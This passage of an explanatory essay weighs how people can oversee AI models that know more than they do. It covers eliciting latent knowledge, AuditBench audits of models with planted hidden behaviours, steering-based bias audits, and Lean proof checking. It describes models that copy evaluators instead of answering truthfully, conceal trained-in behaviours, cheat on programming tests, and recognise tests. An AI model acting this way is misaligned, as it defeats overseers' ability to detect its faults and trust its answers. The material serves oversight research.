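| A thief takes it in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A fake replaces it unnoticed | In the room | Gone | In the room |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, where people can't supply the right answer. Suppose an overseer thinks the two reporters are equally likely and asks 10,000 questions whose answers people know. Both reporters would get every question right, so they would still be equally likely. The test would rule out a careless reporter but not a human simulator.

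Mistakes in the training labels make this worse. If people mislabel 1% of 10,000 cases in a predictable way, a human simulator can match all 10,000 labels while a direct translator matches only 9,900, so training would favour the simulator.

### Why people's checks might not expose it

Several methods from earlier sections would fail against a human simulator. It could give the same wrong answer on every run, so repeating the question would not expose the error. A reviewer who watched the same video would uphold the wrong answer on appeal.

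Christiano and colleagues considered giving people AI assistants, including ones trained through debate, to help them recognise subtler thefts and label those cases correctly. This would narrow the gap between what the predictor uses and what people understand, but training could then produce a reporter that simulates the better-informed people. That reporter would still answer wrongly whenever the predictor used something that even they didn't understand. The gap could persist because training a network may find useful patterns more efficiently than any process that also explains them to people.

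Consistency checks look more promising. Suppose the same swap happens in two nearly identical scenes, but a reflection reveals the fake in only one of them. A human simulator would report the theft only in that scene. An overseer who compared the two answers might realise that the reporter was tracking what people can see rather than where the diamond was.

Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest penalising such inconsistencies in training. A human simulator would then have to account for all the other scenes an overseer might compare, and answering honestly might become the easiest way to pass. Their counterexample is a reporter that learns to look consistent on every check people can apply. They suspect that some set of false answers would always pass, because people usually can't establish the truth from consistency alone. They also need assumptions, such as that a simple theory that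 has worked before will keep working. Christiano and colleagues call their argument "very far from watertight", and think some consistency check might make answering honestly take much less computation than pretending to.

The counterexample applies to checks that developers use in training. If they hold some checks back, training doesn't directly reward the reporter for passing them, so those checks are better evidence than the ones used in training. But they work only if someone can construct a scene in which the theft is visible.

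The report also considers favouring reporters with simpler computations. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while a direct translator only has to map the predictor's concepts to human ones. But if the predictor is large and its concepts are unfamiliar, that mapping could be more complex than the model of people. Christiano and colleagues found no method that worked in every case they could imagine, but concluded that developers would have to use more than the reporter's answers.

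The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, rejects a method if it fails in any plausible case, however unusual. In early 2022, it offered prizes for solutions, received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. Most of the proposals resembled ideas it had already considered, and it grouped the main types of proposal by the counterexamples to them.

### A theorem about feedback

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalized part of this argument. In one of their examples, a model is trained on an engineer's labels of whether code is correct. It could learn to predict whether the code works or whether the engineer would think it works. If the engineer labels every training example correctly, both strategies score perfectly in training, but they give different answers later on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

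The paper proves two results about models that perform as well as possible under the feedback they receive:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, every such model will copy the evaluator instead of answering honestly.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce a model that copies the evaluator.

The second result applies only if the training method isn't biased towards any of the models that perform equally well. Real training methods are often biased, for example towards simpler solutions, and nobody knows whether these biases favour honest models. The theorem therefore shows that perfect feedback on a model's answers is not enough to guarantee an honest model. It doesn't show that honest models are impossible or even unlikely, despite the paper's title. Friedl and colleagues also assume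 that people and the model share the same concepts, which makes their problem easier than the one in the vault.

They suggest that developers could use a model's internals to provide some of the feedback. That would help only if people can interpret the internals reliably, which researchers have begun to test.

### Searching for hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools that test a model from the outside with tools that look inside it, using 56 models with planted faults. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, with four versions of each, and trained every model not to admit to its behaviour. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another was giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic while treating everyone else normally.

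An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model by chat, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

The most successful tools changed how the investigator prompted the model:

- **Text completion** has the model continue a piece of plain text outside the chat format.
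- **User sampling** has it write what the user might say next.
- **Prefilling** supplies the first words of its reply.

Each tool also came in an assisted version, in which another model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results.

| Tool added to chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Assisted text completion | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | Black-box | 53.2% |
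| Assisted prefilling | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without assistance | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The three assisted tools beat all five white-box tools. Two of the white-box tools altered the model's activations to steer its answers. The other three translated the activations into words or labelled features. They included activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

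The "black-box" methods here include text completion, which requires control over the raw text that goes into the model. An ordinary user with a chat window doesn't have that control. A person contesting a decision would usually be closer to the 35.5% condition and have no AI investigator to keep asking questions.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. They trained half of the models on invented documents that described it and the other half on example conversations that displayed it. Assisted text completion succeeded on more than 80% of the document-trained models, perhaps because continuing plain text resembles how they were trained. The overall success rate of 58.0% implies a rate of about 31% on the conversation-trained models.

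The results also depended on how the models were trained not to confess. The milder method trained them on examples of replies that revealed nothing. With this method, white-box tools raised average success on document-trained models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made little difference on conversation-trained ones. With a stronger method that also penalised confessions, white-box tools lowered success by about 4 percentage points on both kinds of model. On the hardest group, conversation-trained models given the stronger training, no tool of either type beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

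An auditor of a real model wouldn't know which of the groups the model resembled. It might resemble none of them, because its faults would probably have arisen during ordinary training rather than a short training run designed to plant them.

### Why a good tool may not help

Some tools revealed useful evidence but didn't help the investigator find the behaviour, partly because the investigator often didn't use them. In two-thirds of the runs where it had unassisted text completion, it never tried the tool. When it could supply the opening of a reply, it often chose words the model would probably have produced anyway. The assisted versions generated varied prompts automatically, which helps explain why they did so much better.

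Tools can also distract investigators. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on them. Summaries of conversations from Petri, a program that tests models automatically, were also distracting. Investigators that read them questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of these investigators used their questions to follow up Petri's suggestions. Overall success fell to 30.9%, although Petri helped with some behaviours that appear only over several turns.

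Relevant evidence doesn't always lead an investigator to the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that merely returned the expected test results. A white-box tool found a good clue, activity related to the input and output formats of programming competitions. But the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating.

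White-box evidence sometimes helped the investigator succeed. On one model sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a tool that labels features in the activations. The labels mentioned AI governance, so the investigator asked about AI policy. But two of the assisted black-box tools led to success in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

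Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a more capable investigator might make better use of noisy evidence. The experiment therefore measures how well Haiku used the tools, not how much information the activations contain.

### A bias that the first outside test missed

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about examining a model's internals. It tested language models on simulated decisions about credit, criminal trials, university admissions and medical diagnosis. For the credit task, each model judged 1,000 loan applicants. The outside test varied whether the applicant was described as a man or a woman and compared the predicted risks of bad credit.

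The inside test left the applicant's gender out of the text and changed how the model represented it. The researchers first found a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to gender. They removed whatever the activations already contained along that direction, then added the vector back in different amounts:

*h*′ = *h*₀ + λ*v*,

where *h*₀ is the neutral activation, *v* the steering vector, and λ runs from −1 at the masculine end to 1 at the feminine end. The slope of the model's prediction against λ measures its sensitivity to gender.

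For Llama 3.1 8B, the outside test showed a gap of only 0.7 percentage points, but the inside test showed a slope of about 5 points, with higher predicted risk towards the masculine end. The researchers then tried a second outside test, which gave applicants first names without stating their gender. The last column of the table uses only the most strongly gendered names. A negative figure means lower predicted risk for women.

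| Model | Inside test | Stated gender | First names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.1 | −0.7 | −4.3 |
| Ministral 8B | −2.4 | −1.2 | −2.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.2 | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| Finance version of Llama 3 8B | −3.7 | +1.1 | −1.8 |

The sizes aren't strictly comparable, because the inside figure is the change per unit of λ and the full scale from masculine to feminine covers two units. But the tests using names confirmed the direction of the bias in all four models, including the finance model, where stating the gender had shown the opposite bias.

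The trial task is harder to interpret. The models had to convict or acquit defendants based on a single statement in either African American or mainstream white English. For Saul-7B, a model built for legal work, the dialect changed the conviction rate by 2.9 points, while steering along a race vector gave a slope of 19.7. A race vector from another set of texts gave a slope of only 4.6. When the prompt stated the speaker's race, all four models convicted Black speakers less often, by 6 to 15 points, although steering towards the same concept made convictions more likely.

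Cyberey and colleagues treat the conflict between the outside tests as a sign that such tests are unreliable. It could also mean the models react differently to a racial label than to a dialect, in which case both results are true of the inputs tested. Steering, which changes activations directly, may put a model in a state that no real application would produce. The researchers checked for side effects in the credit task and found that steering barely changed how much other facts, such as credit history, affected the predictions. They didn't confirm the trial results with a second outside test of the kind they used for credit.

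### Finding a fault and measuring one

The two studies set different tasks. The investigator in *AuditBench* had to discover an unknown behaviour, and most of the white-box tools gave it more material to interpret. Cyberey and colleagues already suspected gender and race bias, and used model internals to measure how strongly the decisions depended on gender and race. Internals seem more useful when the auditor has a specific question about a concept that is hard to isolate in words, while varied prompts seem better for finding out what to ask.

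Neither study shows that one kind of access can replace the other. The names test needed only black-box access, so the credit bias was detectable from outside all along. But the first outside test had missed it, and the inside test gave the researchers a reason to look again. An auditor with both kinds of access could use the model's internals to choose the next test and confirm the result on ordinary inputs. As with paired tests, an applicant would still need a test of her own case.

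### Later comparisons

Later studies don't show a general advantage from access to a model's internals. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied faults that nobody had planted. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code that produces random numbers from 2 to 11, giving the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When an AI investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. The investigator found what the error depended on without any access to internals, and a full investigation of this kind typically cost $1 to $2.

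The researchers then tested whether a target model's internals could help an AI system predict the results of such probes without running them. The system read the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated whether the edit would change the target model's behaviour. None of three tools for reading activations improved its predictions. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies. Liu and Yang found something similar when they let an AI auditor see the weights of two clinical models.

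Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the same kinds of tools had worked better on planted behaviours because planting a behaviour can leave traces in the activations that stand out as unrelated to the current prompt. A natural fault is often a reaction to something in the prompt. The tools usually detected both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Among edits that changed the behaviour, one tool's descriptions made the causal link explicit in only 0.6% of cases.

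This experiment favours outside testing in one respect, because it included only behaviours that a change to the prompt could alter. The tools could only read activations, so the result doesn't count against steering. A November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, cites the same work and describes making such tools useful to AI auditors as an open challenge.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the answer can depend on the fault. They planted biases about patients' race, gender or age in medical models and had an AI auditor look for them. All three white-box tools helped the auditor find the racial bias, but steering made it worse at finding the age bias. Outside questioning worked best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning, which many did without being trained to.

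Wang and colleagues also warn that planting a fault can damage a model in ways that distort the comparison. Training to answer only "yes" or "no" had left some models in an older test set unable to give any reason for a decision, which makes questioning look less useful than it would be with a realistic model. Results varied between models with the same planted bias, depending on how much of their original ability they had kept, so a tool's success on one set of models is weak evidence about how it will perform on another set.

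### Audits before release

Developers already examine models' internals when outside tests can't settle a question. Karvonen and colleagues describe examples from Anthropic's system cards, its published reports on how it tested its models. In the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic describes using interpretability tools to look for signs that a model had recognised a test without mentioning it, or was reasoning about its grader. These questions have no ground truth, and Anthropic mostly hedges about how far to trust the tools. Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom work at Anthropic, argue that if such tools fail on simpler questions with known answers, that is a bad sign for these harder ones.

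A model that detects a test may behave differently in real use, so even a thorough audit could miss its faults. When asked, the models in Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring tests could usually identify that they were being tested for bias, though it is unclear whether this affected their rankings. The problem mainly affects tests that use invented cases, because appeals and random checks of past decisions examine outputs from ordinary use. Those reviews can expose an error only if the reviewer can find out the right answer.

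## Can overseers correct a model that knows more than they do?

Overseers can correct a model that knows more than they do when something other than their own judgement can settle the dispute, such as a proof that a computer can check or an outcome that anyone can observe. Without such a check, their disagreement becomes weaker evidence of error as the model improves, and beyond some point overriding the model adds more mistakes than it removes.

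### When overriding reduces errors

Suppose a method flags *N* of a model's outputs and a reviewer replaces every one with her own answer. Let *m* be the share of flagged outputs that were right to begin with, and *h* the share of her replacements that are right. The number of errors among them goes from *N*(1 − *m*) to *N*(1 − *h*), so overriding helps only if

*h* > *m*.

Both figures describe flagged outputs only. In the earlier example, 180 of the 670 flagged outputs were wrong, so *m* was about 73%, although the model was right 98% of the time overall. If a reviewer replaced all 670 and was right 90% of the time, 67 errors would remain. If she was right 70% of the time, 201 would remain, more than the original 180. Her usual accuracy is a poor predictor of her accuracy on flagged cases, because they are often harder than average.

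The difference *h* − *m* is also the rate of rescues (wrong answers made right) minus the rate of regressions (right answers made wrong). *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts both for systems that replace a model's most common answer when enough other answers agree on a different one. When the helpers were more accurate than the model, 84% of overrides were rescues if seven of the eight answers had to agree, but only 54% if all eight did. The unanimous overrides involved five questions, so the drop may be due to chance, but it suggests that requiring more agreement isn't a reliable way to find the overrides worth making.

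If a reviewer overrides the model every time she disagrees with it, the final answers are her own. Her review then changes accuracy by the difference between her accuracy and the model's, which is a loss whenever the model is more accurate. To improve on a more accurate model, she has to override it selectively, in disagreements where she is more likely than the model to be right.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) gives a formal version of this requirement, called Human Correction. Whenever the final decision follows the person against the algorithm, the algorithm must be more likely wrong than right. People meet this requirement if they spot "broken leg" cases more often than they invent exceptions. The phrase comes from an old psychology example in which a formula predicts that someone will go to the cinema, but an observer knows he has just broken his leg.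 In a loan dispute, the equivalent is a payroll record that the bank's model never received. If more than two answers are possible, though, the algorithm being wrong isn't enough, because the person may be wrong too.

The size of a disagreement between an AI and a person is a poor guide to when the person's input would help. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) tested a rule for requesting human input wherever the two were likely to differ most. Rules that also factored in how much the input would help predict the outcome consistently did better.

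A second person can prevent some bad overrides. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examines a procedure in which a person and an AI decide separately, and another person independently breaks any tie. When the AI was right, the tiebreaker sided with it 71% of the time, while people who received its answer as advice switched to it 34% of the time. The procedure was more accurate mainly because the AI was usually right and tiebreakers overruled it less often. It didn't filter out more of the AI's wrong answers.

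### What happens as errors become rarer

The table shows what happens to a method that always flags 90% of wrong outputs and 5% of correct ones, as the model improves.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Flags per 10,000 outputs | Errors among them | Precision | Accuracy a replacement needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 670 | 180 | 27% | over 73% |
| 0.5% | about 543 | 45 | 8.3% | over 91.7% |
| 0.1% | about 509 | 9 | 1.8% | over 98.2% |

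The model in the last row makes a twentieth as many errors as the model in the first row, but reviewers still have to read three-quarters as many flagged outputs. They read about 57 flagged outputs for each error they find, compared with fewer than 4 for the first model. To keep precision at 27%, the method's false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.25%.

The table assumes a constant detection rate. Better methods could raise it, but it could fall if the remaining errors are mostly ones the model repeats every time, which many anomaly signals miss.

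A flag that is too weak to justify reversing an output can still justify delaying it. In the last row, holding every flagged action for a thorough review would delay about 509 actions to stop 9 wrong ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong action does more than about 57 times as much harm as a delay, as it might with a large payment that nobody can recover. But the review only helps if the reviewer knows enough to find the error.

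### When the human answer is wrong

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for unpublished theoretical physics problems whose answers were easy to verify but hard to guess. They gave the resulting 50 problems, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day or less, to five AI agents. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run code, initially seemed to get several wrong. The experts then rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors. After they corrected these errors, Astra's answer was right in every such case.

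Its final score was 49 out of 50. It missed only the question about finding an equation that would produce a given curve, and the researchers concede that the solution plays on the question's wording.

How likely a model is to be wrong when it disagrees with an expert therefore depends on the model. Suppose that four of the experts' original solutions were wrong. Astra would have disagreed with the experts on five problems and been wrong on one of them, or 20%. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, got 29 problems wrong, so it would have disagreed with the experts on at most 33, and at least 88% of its disagreements would have been its own mistakes.

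Ansari, Sun and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026). Physicists examined 308 apparent model errors from six physics benchmarks and judged only 19 (6%) to be genuine. In 194 cases the question or its reference answer was defective, and in 95 the automatic grader had rejected a correct answer. One grader gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the reference answer was written in the equivalent form √6*P*/18.

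The 6% doesn't apply to every disagreement, because for four of the benchmarks the physicists looked only at questions where the grader had rejected all of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts. Questions that a model fails every time are more likely to be flawed.

After the corrections, the model still made real mistakes, including on 21% of its attempts at the physics questions from one well-known exam. On one question, it correctly found 48, 16 and 128 in all four attempts, but then added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the numbers themselves. An overseer who could never have found those numbers could catch the mistake by rereading the question. She can make a sound objection without knowing as much as the model, as long as someone can check the objection.

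When a person disagrees with a strong model, both answers need checking. The experts in Chandra and colleagues' study went back to their own solutions and found the errors, rather than deferring to Astra. This process would miss a mistake that Astra and an expert shared. Two independent calculations seldom arrive at the same wrong number, but some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

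Both studies also used questions with definite answers. They give little reason to defer to a model when nobody can redo the work.

### Sorting outputs by what can settle a dispute

How well oversight holds up as models improve depends on what could show that an output is wrong.

| What can settle the dispute | Example | What the overseer must do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proof that a computer can check | A mathematical theorem | Read the statement and its definitions | Expert time spent on definitions |
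| A later outcome | A forecast for next year | Compare predictions with results | Waiting for enough results |
| Neither | Advice on a 50-year policy | Check the parts that can be checked | Errors that nobody finds |

One piece of work often contains outputs from more than one row. In physics, a calculation has a definite answer, but the choice of which problem to work on doesn't. Chandra and colleagues think that current agents lack physicists' "taste" in problems and dwell on details that people find uninteresting. They say this is an impression from experience that they can't quantify. If an agent disagreed with physicists about which problem mattered, no one could settle it with an answer key.

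### Proofs that a computer can check

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities of Lean and Mathlib, its main library of definitions and theorems, certified that the proof was correct.

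Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof traces every step back to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. If every step passes, the theorem follows. The check doesn't depend on why the author chose a step or where the argument is heading, so people can rely on the result without knowing either.

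Lean can't establish that the theorem is the one people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ.

This is false in Lean, because its natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice that mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A misstatement that happens to be true is more dangerous, because Lean would accept its proof.

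A proof can also establish less than the accompanying paper claims. OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers in October 2026, and according to Xena, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean code existed could easily have assumed so. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but its headline Lean theorem is a corollary.

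The communities that certified the Riemann proof therefore checked four things:

1. **The statement is right.** It was already in Mathlib, and experts in number theory and Lean had vetted it.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people reported that it did.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the one in Mathlib exactly.
4. **The proof is valid.** Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

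Only the first check depended on people understanding the mathematics, and it covered a short statement and its definitions rather than all 17 million lines. The other checks were mostly computing. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of the independent checkers took about 28 minutes. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, which is made by the company whose model found the proof. The result came from the checkers, which anyone can run again, so it doesn't depend on Claude's opinion.

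This kind of check also lets the overseer refuse to accept a theorem until its proof passes, without having to show that the model is wrong. However, a failed proof doesn't show that the theorem is false.

Formal proof checking should keep working as models become more capable, because a step's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. Its weak points are the checker and the statement being proved. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* advises treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, by building them in an isolated environment and running several independent checkers on an exported copy. It adds that even then, people have to trust that Lean's logic is sound, that no bug affects all the checkers at once, and that the trusted statement contains no mistake. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes the repair of a bug that could have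 led Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, to accept a false theorem.

Writing formal proofs used to take the most work. By Hales's account, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took around 20 work-years by hand. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines proving Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. According to the post on Xena, an ordinary machine ran out of memory trying to compile that proof, but a borrowed one with 96 processor cores succeeded.

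It is now harder to get experts to check definitions carefully. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. A statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, needed more than 10,000 lines beyond what Mathlib contains. If models start to prove theorems about concepts that people have never studied, checking the statement could become as hard as checking a proof once was.

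### Is a proof that nobody understands enough?

Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that many mathematicians doubt AI-generated proofs are much use if people can't understand them. They want a proof to teach them something, and the Riemann proof would run to about 60,000 pages in ordinary mathematical writing. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, offers a 265-page guide to the argument, written with the help of three AI systems. The guide derives the result from thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Rubinstein had also checked the Lean proof separately, and it passed, so mathematicians could be sure the theorem was true before they could explain why.

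This objection concerns how valuable a proof is, not whether it is correct. Someone who needs only the result, for instance to bound the number of primes in some range, can use it today. A certified proof is also better to study than an uncertain one, since nobody risks spending years on an argument that turns out to have a gap.

But the objection partly applies to overseers too. People need to understand a field to choose good definitions and to notice when a formal statement leaves something out. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics, but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. An overseer has to understand what a theorem states, but she doesn't need to understand its proof or have an explanation of the computation Claude used to find that proof.

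This only works for claims that people can state formally, such as theorems and some properties of software. Nobody has formally defined what makes a loan refusal or a cancer diagnosis right.

### Outputs that later events settle

An overseer can compare a model's forecasts with what happened without knowing anything about the subject. If events the model rated 90% likely happen only 80% of the time, she can treat its next 90% forecast as 80%. This correction satisfies the rule for overriding even though she couldn't have made the forecasts herself. Yuan and colleagues' system also learned from past outcomes to correct a strong forecaster, but the corrections came from a second model, not a less knowledgeable person.

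A single outcome proves little, because an event with a 10% chance will sometimes happen. The overseer needs a record of many forecasts, and the record has to be longer for a better model. For an 80% chance of detecting an error at the usual standard of statistical significance, she needs about 85 forecasts if the model's "90%" really means 80%, and nearly 1,000 if its "99%" really means 98%. These figures assume that the outcomes are independent, so she would learn far less from a thousand forecasts about one election.

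The larger problem is time, because developers will have replaced a model before anyone can check its ten-year forecasts. An overseer can score the same model on questions that settle within weeks, but a good record on those doesn't guarantee good forecasts over a decade. In the meantime, consistency checks like the ones Fluri and colleagues ran on a chess engine and on forecasters can reveal contradictions, but they seldom show which answer is wrong.

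Some decisions, such as loan refusals, also prevent the outcome that would show whether they were right. A bank could test its refusals by lending to a random sample of the applicants its model would refuse. It would lose money on the loans that default, but it would learn how often its refusals are wrong. It could then adjust its threshold or its model without knowing how the model works.

Outcomes also arrive too late to help with the decision that relied on the forecast. An overseer can use them to judge how far to trust the next forecast, but a person who acted on the last one may already have suffered the loss. For high-stakes decisions, overseers therefore have to combine scoring with delays or limits on what the model can do until its record is long enough.

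### Outputs that nothing settles

Suppose a model advises a government on how to supply a country's electricity over the next 50 years. Most of the results will come too late to correct the advice, and they won't show how the alternatives would have turned out. Disagreements over the advice may also be partly about values, such as how much today's taxpayers should sacrifice for people not yet born. Nobody can measure how often the model or an official would be right, so nobody can know whether overriding the model reduces errors.

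The overseer can still check parts of the advice, which may rest on calculations she can have redone, facts she can look up, and short-range forecasts she can score. Suppose the advice depends on 20 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true. The chance that all 20 are true is 82%. If she verifies 15 and corrects any that are wrong, the chance rises to 95%. Checking the claims doesn't test whether the recommendation follows from them, and that may be where her judgment differs from the model's.

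Debate could help with that step, but in experiments it made little difference for weaker judges who could already see all the evidence. Those experiments also used questions with known answers so that the judges could be scored. Applying the results to 50-year policy means assuming that judges do about as well when no answer exists to compare with. And if a model has learned to report what people would believe, its advice may look best on questions beyond their understanding.

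A model's success on problems with easily checked answers is weak evidence that it is reliable on other problems. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI and expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". If Yudkowsky is right, models may improve fastest where disputes are easy to settle, so their successes there would overstate how reliable they are elsewhere. There is a little evidence for such a gap. Ansari and colleagues tried AI agents on several open problems in theoretical physics. The agents didn't fully solve any of them and made much less progress than similar agents had made in mathematics.

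Officials may still have good reasons to overrule the model. They answer to voters, and voters are entitled to choose a policy that the model rates as worse. But these are arguments about who should decide, and they don't show that the official's choice is more likely to work.

A government could also settle part of the question by trying two policies in different regions for five years, after agreeing in advance which results would count for or against each. The trial would delay the full policy and miss effects that take decades to appear. But it would give people evidence they could use without following the model's reasoning, while they could still change course.
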